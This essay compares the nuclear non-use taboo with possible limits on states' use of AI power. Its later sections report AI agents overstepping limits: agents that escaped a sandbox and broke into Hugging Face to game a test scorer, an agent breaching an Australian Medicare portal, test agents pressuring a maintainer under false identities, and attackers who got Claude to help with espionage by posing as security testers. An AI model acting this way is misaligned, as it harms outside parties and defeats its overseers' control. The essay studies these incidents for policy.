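# Why AI power has no clear line of non-use like the one on nuclear weapons, and how its use might be restrained

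## How the line between nuclear use and non-use restrains states

Artificial intelligence (AI) power is the influence a state gains over others by using AI against them through economic, cyber, informational and military channels. It is an open question whether any limit on that use can form. The usual comparison is with nuclear restraint, which has rested partly on a clear line, because everyone could see whether a state had exploded a nuclear weapon in war.

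The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union and seven other states later built nuclear weapons, but nobody has exploded one in a conflict since 1945 (MacDonald, 2022, *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*). Few people expected this. In 1960 the front page of the New York Times carried the novelist C. P. Snow's warning that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals drastically. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody at the time seemed to find the claim extravagant. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes in *The Nuclear Taboo* how governments contemplated nuclear use in their military plans, alliances and public commitments.

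Explanations of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons rely on a few terms. A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and a taboo is a norm so strong that governments hardly consider breaking it. A threshold is a point in a conflict that both sides treat as the start of a different kind of conflict once it is crossed, as when an army that has been shelling a border town marches over the border. A bright line is a threshold so clear that both sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it.

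In the study of bargaining, a focal point is an outcome that parties converge on without an agreement because it stands out to all of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gave the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each goes to a spot so obvious that each is sure the other is sure it is obvious to both of them. Their meeting depends on common knowledge, which is something each party knows, knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

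Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about what states may do, from the record of non-use that it helps produce. She calls it a "bright line" norm because a state that crosses from non-use to use immediately enters a new world with unforeseeable consequences. The taboo is odd in that states may own nuclear weapons and openly prepare to use them, and the law against their use is incomplete. The World Court advised in 1996 that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but it reached no firm conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence where a state's survival is at stake. A treaty in force since 2021 bans the weapons, though MacDonald found that no state possessing them had signed it. The nuclear powers are therefore restrained mostly by an expectation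 about a single act.

### Why the line falls at zero

Schelling's explanation starts from the fact that, by about 1960, engineers could build nuclear weapons with a smaller explosive yield than the largest conventional bombs. Blast alone therefore no longer separated nuclear weapons from conventional ones. A planner could reasonably ask what was so terrible about using a nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea, or a nuclear mine to block a mountain pass.

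Schelling accepted the planner's point about size but argued that nuclear weapons are still different, because a powerful tradition holds that they are and each side expects the other to recognise it. He compared the line with a political border. The ground a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border was much like the ground a hundred miles south, but an army that crossed the border would still have changed the war, because there was no other obvious stopping place beyond it. A limit of this kind gets its authority from the expectations that have formed around it, and very little from the terrain or the weapon. In that sense the line is a convention that arose as if by agreement, though nobody had agreed to it.

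Schelling used puzzles he had given to an informal sample of people to explain why the convention settled on no use, even though a little use might have suited some governments better. In one puzzle, two commanders on a map each wanted as much ground as possible without a clash, and each had to choose a stopping line without communicating. A clear majority on both sides chose the river. The 15 people who ignored it drew 14 different lines. A river differs in kind from everything around it, whereas a line two miles east of the river differs only in degree from one three miles east.

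Schelling then imagined a nuclear version, in which a group of people win a prize if they all write down the same limit on nuclear weapons without consulting one another. The limit can cover the size of the weapon, the targets, the means of delivery, who may fire and how often. Schelling predicted that few people would match anyone who proposed a maximum yield or a list of permitted targets, since no particular number stands out, while "no size, on any target" needs no explanation. He saw the same advantage of "none" over "some" in the non-use of gas in the Second World War, and a similar preference for conspicuous boundaries in the Korean War. Zero is also a limit that a government can keep to. Once it has used one small weapon against one ship, it has no evident principle for refusing to use a second or a larger one, and its enemy has no reason to believe that it will refuse.

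This evidence is suggestive at best, because the puzzles had only a few dozen respondents and the nuclear version was a thought experiment. Schelling's rules also allowed "no limit at all," an answer that stands out just as well. Focal points can explain why any limit on nuclear use is likely to form at zero, but not why one formed.

Schelling did not treat the line as sacred either. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a paper in which Schelling advised that any American use of nuclear weapons should be selective and convey risk and resolve to the Soviet leadership, and that destroying targets should be incidental. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds this advice hard to reconcile with Schelling's writing on stability. He quotes the defence official Paul Nitze, who later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets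 might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and eventually somebody would see the advantage of striking first. Schelling had himself described this problem, the lack of a stopping place, a year before he wrote the Berlin paper.

In 1960 Schelling thought that the main inhibition might vanish with the first use, because in the next war neither side could assume that the other still regarded nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. A state that ends the record of non-use therefore gives up an expectation that protects it as well as its enemies, and it has more to lose with each year the record lasts. The record had no such value at the start. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington during the Korean War to plead against using the bomb, hardly anyone, as Schelling remembered it, was worried about spoiling a tradition of non-use. By 2005 he described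 the accumulated years as an investment that the nuclear states shared.

Schelling had also become less certain that a single use of nuclear weapons would end the prohibition. He admitted that nobody knows what would have happened if President Truman had used the bomb against Chinese troops in Korea. A repeat of the horror of Hiroshima might have strengthened the prohibition, or the bomb might have come to look like an effective weapon that reduced casualties on both sides.

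Schelling's best evidence that the expectation of non-use had spread beyond the West is Soviet military spending. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet military spent heavily on aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs. That ability would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling also pointed to Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union was defeated without, as far as he had read or heard, any public discussion of using nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence, because public silence reveals little about what officials considered in private.

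### Making the line and trying to remove it

Tannenwald disputes this account's assumption that focal points are natural. She argues that what stands out depends on politics, culture and history, and that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons "had to be created" before anyone could converge on it. The line barely existed in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings, and the US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities much as it had dropped conventional ones.

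Truman did much to set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. He refused to give the military custody of them, put them under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and reserved the decision to use them for the president. In January 1946 the first resolution of the UN General Assembly called for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. In August 1948 a UN commission defined a new category, weapons of mass destruction, which grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones. Mass protest followed, and the Stockholm petition of 1950 to ban the bomb quickly collected 500 million signatures. A communist-led peace council had launched the petition, and it served the Soviet aim of discrediting American weapons, but Tannenwald thinks it also had wide appeal of its own. She argues more broadly that the prohibition developed partly against the wishes of the United States, which did not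 want to lose the option of using nuclear weapons.

The Eisenhower administration tried to regain the option of using nuclear weapons. Schelling traces this attempt using *Danger and Survival*, a history by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. In February 1953 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" that set atomic weapons apart. In October he said that "somehow or other" the government must remove the taboo on using them. Within weeks Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States, in the event of hostilities, would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". In March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, he said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military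 targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Eisenhower also gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies when they could not reach him, according to MacDonald.

These episodes show that the leaders of the strongest nuclear power did not accept the line. They are also evidence that it existed, since Dulles had no reason to campaign against it if it restrained nobody. Schelling reads the policy paper and the bullet remark as attempts to persuade people to abandon the distinction. He doubted that talk could do this, because a tacit convention exists in people's minds and a government cannot cancel it as it can a treaty. Dulles may also have doubted that talk was enough. Bundy suggests that when Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina,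 they hoped, among other things, to make such use internationally acceptable.

In September 1964 President Johnson took the opposite position. He said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that, after 19 years without use, using one would be "a political decision of the highest order". Under Eisenhower's policy paper, an officer could ask whether a nuclear weapon was the best tool for a given target, but after Johnson's statement, military usefulness alone was no longer enough to justify using one.

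Some of the hardest disputes concerned devices that promised to do less harm. The neutron bomb, a very small weapon, would kill with radiation at distances where its blast and heat were comparatively moderate. Opponents argued in the early 1960s, and again under President Carter, that commanders would be tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons remained off limits, and that its use would lead step by step to the use of larger weapons. Carter's government did not go ahead with it. Engineers also proposed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as blasting harbours and canals. According to Schelling, the decisive objection was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. A 1970s plan to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns was unanimously dismissed, and he never heard anyone give a reason.

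Schelling observed in 1960 that a programme of "nuclear dynamite" for moving earth would help to wear down the line between nuclear use and non-use, and that a suspension of nuclear tests would reinforce it. A bright line is hard to keep because its defenders have to refuse exceptions that look harmless or even humane, since each exception turns a difference in kind into a difference of degree.

The line is still in dispute. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, from the University of California's IGCC, describes how the rule against any nuclear use could conflict with the moral argument that a small, precise weapon might kill fewer people than conventional fighting. MacDonald adds that battlefield nuclear weapons, and threats such as President Putin's over Ukraine, can erode the taboo even if no one uses a nuclear weapon.

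### Other explanations of non-use

Many strategists would say that states refrain from using nuclear weapons because they fear nuclear retaliation, and that norms add little. This is probably right between the superpowers, and Schelling accepted it. He noted that his own cases of non-use all involved possible use against an opponent without nuclear weapons.

Deterrence has trouble explaining those cases. Mutual deterrence covers only some of the world's hostile relationships, as The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* points out. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counted ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states since the nuclear age began, and judged that the non-nuclear side started five of them. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the British Falkland Islands in 1982. In Paul's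 view, such governments took the risk partly because they believed the other side would not break the prohibition. A defender of deterrence can reply that some non-nuclear states had a nuclear patron who might have retaliated for them. That reply works for North Vietnam but not for Argentina, which had no such patron.

Perhaps states did not use nuclear weapons because the weapons would not have helped them. Paul lists several reasons of this sort: nuclear weapons cannot achieve the aims of many limited wars, their use may damage the morale of a state's own troops, allies may object, and the tactical situation may not suit them. These reasons explain a good deal, since a government that wants to hold territory has little reason to contaminate it. They explain less well the cases in which planners did see a use, such as against an invasion fleet at sea, and Paul himself thought some attacks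 on non-nuclear opponents would have made military sense.

In that article he still wrote of a "taboo", in an admittedly loose sense. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) calls it a tradition instead. He argues that a real taboo forbids even discussing a violation, whereas nuclear states keep strategies that call for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He thinks the tradition only partly explains non-use. In his account, it arose because the effects of a nuclear attack are so horrendous that the user's reputation would suffer, and the prospect of that damage led governments to deter themselves. On this view, the restraint can change if circumstances press hard enough. *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, an article on the site of the Indian disarmament campaign CNDP, goes further, arguing that a tradition depends on precedent and reciprocity, so any violation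 ends it by definition. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, gives Paul some support, as it found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans.

The war plans are hard to reconcile with a strict taboo, and Paul seems to have the better argument there. But if the damage to a state's reputation comes from horrendous effects, it should follow mainly from horrendous uses, and it is then unclear why a small weapon used at sea has never been treated as an exception. Explaining that requires a line between no use and any use, as Schelling and Tannenwald describe. The explanations are compatible in any case. They all predict non-use in a confrontation between two nuclear powers, so the historical record cannot show precisely how much of the restraint each one explains.

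### Five properties of the nuclear line

The line between nuclear use and non-use applies only to explosions in war. Nuclear states have threatened and bargained with their weapons all along, and Schelling remarked that the effective use of them over sixty years had been "for influence". Since AI power is influence by definition, a fair comparison is between a nuclear explosion and a particular act that a state might carry out with AI. The comparison depends on how far that act shares the following properties.

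1. The act is discrete. A state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war or it has not, and neither the yield nor the target alters the answer.
2. Everyone can see it. A government could hardly conceal a nuclear explosion in the middle of a war, so the victim, the victim's allies and the public would all learn of a crossing. They can be equally confident, in any year without one, that the line still stands.
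3. Others can attribute it. Only nine states possess the weapons, and the victim of an attack in wartime would usually have little doubt about who was responsible. A bomb in the hands of a terrorist group, a possibility that Schelling took seriously, would be a harder case.
4. Both sides understand it alike. Each treats a first explosion as a change in kind and expects the other to do the same. They need not admit to this, as the Soviet purchases of conventional aircraft showed.
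5. A record backs it. States have now gone more than eighty years without a nuclear explosion in war, and whoever ends that run will have to answer for ending it. The record came last, however. Dulles was already complaining of a taboo in 1953, when it was eight years old, so a line can begin to restrain governments well before it has a long history behind it.

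## Deciding what counts as using AI power

The line on nuclear weapons covers using them, but not owning them or threatening to use them. A similar line for AI would therefore have to separate possession, threat and use. Possession means having the capability, threat means signalling that the owner will use it unless the other side gives way, and use means exercising it.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before he became a critic of them, thought this distinction misleading. *Frightened all over again*, in Peace News, quotes him calling it a mistake to believe that nobody has used nuclear weapons since Nagasaki. He argues that the United States has used them as a gun is used "when you point it at someone's head in a direct confrontation", usually in secret from the American public. *A list of nuclear threats*, which collects such episodes from his book, includes his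 claim that every president since Franklin Roosevelt has acted on the motive to use them this way. In an interview on the National Security Archive's site, he said that both sides were using nuclear weapons as threats over Ukraine.

Ellsberg is right that a threat that changes an opponent's behaviour is a use of the weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. But he also said that the United States had made such threats "dozens of times", which helps to explain why the line covers only explosions. Governments would have repeatedly broken a line against threats, often without the public knowing, so nobody could have relied on it. A limit on AI would likewise have to cover one kind of act and leave out a good deal of unwelcome behaviour.

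Knowing who has AI is less informative than knowing who has nuclear weapons. Few states have nuclear weapons, but almost anyone can rent or download a capable AI model, and a model that drafts contracts can also search for flaws in software. Yet many proposals that borrow from nuclear history are about possession. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Several propose controlling the supply of advanced computer chips, much as states control the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. Such controls might determine who can build the strongest models, but they would reveal little about what a state does with a model it already has. The review excludes works that only argue for extending existing agreements to particular military applications, so it probably understates how much scholars have written about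 use.

Threats are also harder to separate from use with AI than with nuclear weapons. An intruder with lasting access to a foreign network can copy files today and shut the network down next year. A victim who discovers the access cannot tell which the intruder intended, so the access can serve as a threat even if nobody has made one.

For the purpose of drawing a limit, a state uses AI power when it, or someone acting for it, deliberately employs an AI system, or its control over one, against another state or its people, and the AI materially affects the result. Under this definition, training a powerful model or boasting about it does not count as use.

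### An example from each channel

The best-documented case of deliberate use in the cyber channel is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

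Human operators chose the targets, and Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one type of operation, the model spent two to six hours working through a victim's database, then a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. People also decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack. They had got the model to take part by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests. They also had to check its work, because it sometimes reported finding passwords that were useless.

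If Anthropic's attribution is right, this was clearly a use of AI power. But the evidence is Anthropic's reading of its own records, and it could see only what its own model did. A company or ministry that noticed the intrusion would have seen even less. It might have suspected automation from the speed of the requests, but it could not have told from its own network how the work was divided between people and software. The act was also espionage, and states have long spied on one another without treating each new case as something fundamentally different.

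In the informational channel, the strongest evidence of what AI can do comes from experiments, not from a state's campaign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median discussion in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

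The AI models moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI model increased it by 21.3 pence.

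The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, whom they had coached by then. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

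The effects faded, however. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, whereas a foreign government would have to reach people who had not agreed to a long conversation, and would probably have to keep talking to them. Such a campaign would consist of many small attempts at persuasion, and no single conversation would mark its beginning.

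The military example is AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war, where AI was one step in a process that ended with a weapon. Anyone can see that a missile has hit a building, but the damage does not show whether software or an officer first proposed the target, how carefully anyone checked the proposal, or whether the strike would have happened without AI. A limit on AI targeting would therefore depend on facts that only the attacker has.

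A clearer example of using AI power is economic. According to the newsletter *Agents Attack*, the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two of its models in June 2026, then lifted the order after 18 days.

### What blurs use

AI can contribute anything from a small part of a hostile act to nearly all of it, and its share can be hard to describe. After an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the Israeli security company Dream found that an intruder had mapped 21 connected systems in about four days, cracked 85 accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. *Agents Attack* calls the operation autonomous. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted by SC Media, preferred "near-autonomous" because people had selected the targets and set the objectives.

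States could try to settle such disputes with a numerical limit, for instance by banning attacks that are more than half automated. But as with a ceiling on nuclear yield, a slightly higher or lower number would be just as natural a limit. A ban on any use of AI in any hostile act would be a more obvious line, but it would cover even the translation software an intelligence analyst uses, and it is hard to imagine a major power observing it.

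Hostile use can also look like ordinary commerce. GTG-1002 relied on a commercial coding assistant and standard tools that security firms use to test their clients' defences. The operators split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Similarly, when a company cuts off a foreign customer, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is making a business decision or acting on its government's wishes.

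Some effects of using AI power appear only long after the act. Stolen files may become valuable years later, and a government may discover a persuasion campaign after the election it was meant to influence. A nuclear explosion would cause immediate public anger, but a government that announces an old intrusion has to explain why citizens should care about something they never noticed.

Private firms make most of the leading models and hold much of the evidence about how they are used. In the GTG-1002 case, an American company supplied the tool, discovered the misuse and accused a group it linked to China. The Chinese government would have had reason to wonder whether the company was speaking for itself or for the US government.

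AI systems may also act without orders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set a cybersecurity challenge for advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 10 of 122 test runs, the agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people outside the exercise, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for commercial products.

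In October 2026 three US agencies called such behaviour a "control incident". Their voluntary guidance defines this as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Such an incident is not a use of AI power under the definition above, because no state intended it. But the victim sees what the agent did and has no direct way of knowing whether anyone ordered it.

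### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. The incident proved that AI models can take what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls "dangerous actions that no human directed".

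At OpenAI's request, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) summarises their findings in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automated scorer to accept those answers as honest work. OpenAI later found that its scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their results.

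Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that it had informed law enforcement. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, as a customer concerned about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents on 20 July. The company admitted this publicly the next day.

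*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) cites Reuters, whose sources familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed the break-in only after someone had notified the FBI. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the security problems in early July did not know how significant this was. For about a week after the break-in, nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face knew who was responsible.

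Many of the experts consulted for *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, an article from the American think tank AEI, wrongly assumed that a foreign government was probing defences. Knowing the nationality of the software would not have helped them identify who was responsible. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted the irony that a Chinese model had helped one American company defend itself against another.

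Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. Its security staff would have found stolen credentials, many thousands of automated actions over a weekend and, presumably, no demand for money. They would probably have suspected espionage or preparation for sabotage, and tracing the activity to a leading American AI company would have strengthened that suspicion. The true explanation, that software had attacked a ministry to cheat on a test, would have sounded like a feeble cover story. Nobody could have given that explanation in the first week, so a hotline such as the AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could not have passed it on during that time.

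The ministry's suspicion would have been reasonable. In the Taiwanese case that same month, many people suspected China, and the traces were similar. A government that had ordered an intrusion could also claim afterwards that a company's agents had escaped during a test. Even if the victim of an AI intrusion manages to identify the right company, it may not know whether a state was behind it. The victim might wait for more evidence, as Taiwan did when it confirmed the attack without naming a culprit, but waiting would be much harder during a military crisis.

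### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

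OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, exactly three months after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered". By the time he said this, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

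Officials rated the impact of the breach as low, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and complained about the delay. His government also set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a criminal offence had occurred, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

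Australia treated the breach as a company's misconduct and a possible crime. It is an American ally, and its leaders had OpenAI's explanation when they learned of the breach, so they had little reason to suspect Washington. A rival of the United States might have seen the three months of silence as concealment, especially if it had found the evidence itself.

### Six acts compared with a nuclear explosion

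The table lists six acts that a limit on AI power might cover and shows how each scores against the five properties of the nuclear line. The scores are our own judgement.

| Act | Discrete | Visible | Attributable | Understood alike | Backed by a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state spies on foreign networks with AI agents | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| A company's agents break into a foreign network without orders | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
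| A state uses AI to persuade foreign voters | No | No | No | No | No |
| A state bombs a target that AI helped to select | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| A state cuts off foreign access to AI models | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A state causes a blackout with an AI-run cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

The rows for espionage and for agents acting without orders have identical scores, although only espionage is a use of AI power. Cutting off access scores better because the customers lose a service and usually know which government is responsible. A cutoff is only partly discrete, since a government can restrict some users or models and not others. The two sides are also likely to disagree about whether it is a security measure or coercion.

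A blackout is the only act in the table that many governments might already regard as a change in kind, though a victim could at first mistake it for a technical fault. Governments and hackers have not always refrained from causing blackouts, since hackers cut the power in part of Ukraine in December 2015, without today's AI. A line can still form without an unbroken record of restraint, as the early years of the nuclear taboo showed. A more serious problem may be that the rivals see most of these acts differently, because a record of restraint can hardly build up around an act that one side considers routine.

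The gaps in the table overlap with the objections to the nuclear comparison that Hatz collected. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than nuclear material, private firms play a much larger part in AI, and no event has given governments a shared view of its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

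Her defence is persuasive as long as nobody treats the nuclear line as a template. Nuclear history helps identify what makes a limit easy to keep, but it does not show that a limit on AI needs all five properties. Some arms control proposals in her review target specific, well-defined capabilities that both sides would want to restrict and could verify. Applying this approach to acts favours limits that do not depend on measuring how much the AI contributed. For example, a government can see that its power grid has failed, and it can object to an attack on it without knowing how much of the work a model did.

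## Finding a possible line and testing whether a crossing would be seen

A government that wants to restrain a rival's use of AI can announce a red line. A red line is any limit that a state or group has declared, even if it isn't clear enough to be a bright line. Testing a proposed red line means asking what act would cross it, who could observe that act, and how soon they would know. Speed matters because taking back something a rival already holds is usually harder than preventing the rival from gaining it.

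States often get past one another's red lines with a fait accompli, taking something limited without permission and hoping that the victim will accept the loss instead of escalating. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares this to a thief who grabs a rich man's wallet and bets that the man will not attack him to get it back. The thief makes no threat, so the owner never has a chance to refuse.

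States that do this look for weak points in the victim's red lines. Altman (2015) argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that a line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

A line is arbitrary if nothing sets it apart from the alternatives on either side, so a rival can go slightly past it and claim that little has changed. Israel's red lines for Iran's nuclear programme had this problem. JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate* summarises an account by Graham Allison, a former US defence official, in which Israel objected first to Iran converting uranium, then to it producing low-enriched uranium, then to it holding a large stockpile. Each time Iran crossed one line, Israel retreated to the next, and Allison thinks this damaged Israel's credibility.

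If a line is imprecise, the other side has to guess where it is. In 2021 the US special envoy for Iran, Robert Malley, said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". Iran was then enriching uranium to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent typically used in weapons. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, urged the Biden administration to work out which further advances it would threaten force to prevent.

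If a line is incomplete, a rival can reach the same goal by means the line does not cover. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, neither side wanted to fire first. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city without attacking the Western troops there, and Western aircraft then flew supplies over the blockade. Each side improved its position without crossing the line against shooting.

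A line is unverifiable if outsiders cannot confirm that it has been crossed. Brewer and Miller estimated that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in about a month, but would need another year or two to build a weapon that a missile could carry. Inspectors tracked the enrichment but not the later work, so a red line at the finished weapon would have been easy to understand but hard to monitor. A line at some level of enrichment would have been easier to monitor, but fixing one weakness often creates another, and it would have been hard to justify choosing that level over a slightly higher one.

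Altman tested his theory on seizures of territory and found that two-thirds of those since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. He also counted 36 seizures of islands in that period, of which only Argentina's in the Falklands led to war. However, his evidence is about land, and his theory depends on both sides being reluctant to fire first. South Asian Voices' *Review Advancing without Attacking in India Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* cites Kargil in 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied unguarded positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. They had not used force overtly, but India used force as soon as it detected them. A state that exploits what it considers a gray area may therefore find that its victim does not see it as one.

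A clear line can also fail because nobody believes that whoever drew it will act. Altman calls a clear declared policy "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, such as the Western garrison in Berlin. The Soviet Union could not take the city without fighting the American troops stationed there.

### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The UN General Assembly addressed the same subject in resolution 80/23 of December 2025, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

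A government would cross this line by handing the launch decision to software. Only the people who run its nuclear command would see that happen, and foreigners might never learn of it. If the software then launched a missile, everyone would know about the launch but not who or what had ordered it. By then, the state would also have broken the much older line against using nuclear weapons.

The emergency authority that President Eisenhower gave his commanders is a precedent of sorts. A foreign observer could hardly have detected that change from the position of bombers and missiles. Passing the same authority to a computer would be no easier to detect.

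The principle also covers only the decision to launch, not the warnings and analysis on which a leader would base that decision. The United States and China can therefore integrate AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems without breaking it. Lora Saalman, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, considers the principle an important point of agreement between the two countries, but she sees signs that both are doing this. A president with five minutes to respond to an attack reported by an AI system would still have formal control, but might have little basis for doubting the report.

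Even so, states may well observe this limit, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. The most likely exception is a government that fears losing its leadership in a surprise attack and wants to guarantee retaliation. Other governments need little checking, because the pledge mostly commits them to something they already want to do.

### Human involvement in major military action

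Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, according to the American account, reached an understanding about a much wider set of decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", short for super intelligence, which has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026. He added that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026).

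The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. VOA notes that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's wording contains two limits of very different scope. A rule about all military decisions would cover software that routes supply trucks, while a rule about "major" actions would leave out everything below an unspecified size. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since an officer who approves a hundred proposed targets in an hour is involved, and so is one who spends a day on a single target.

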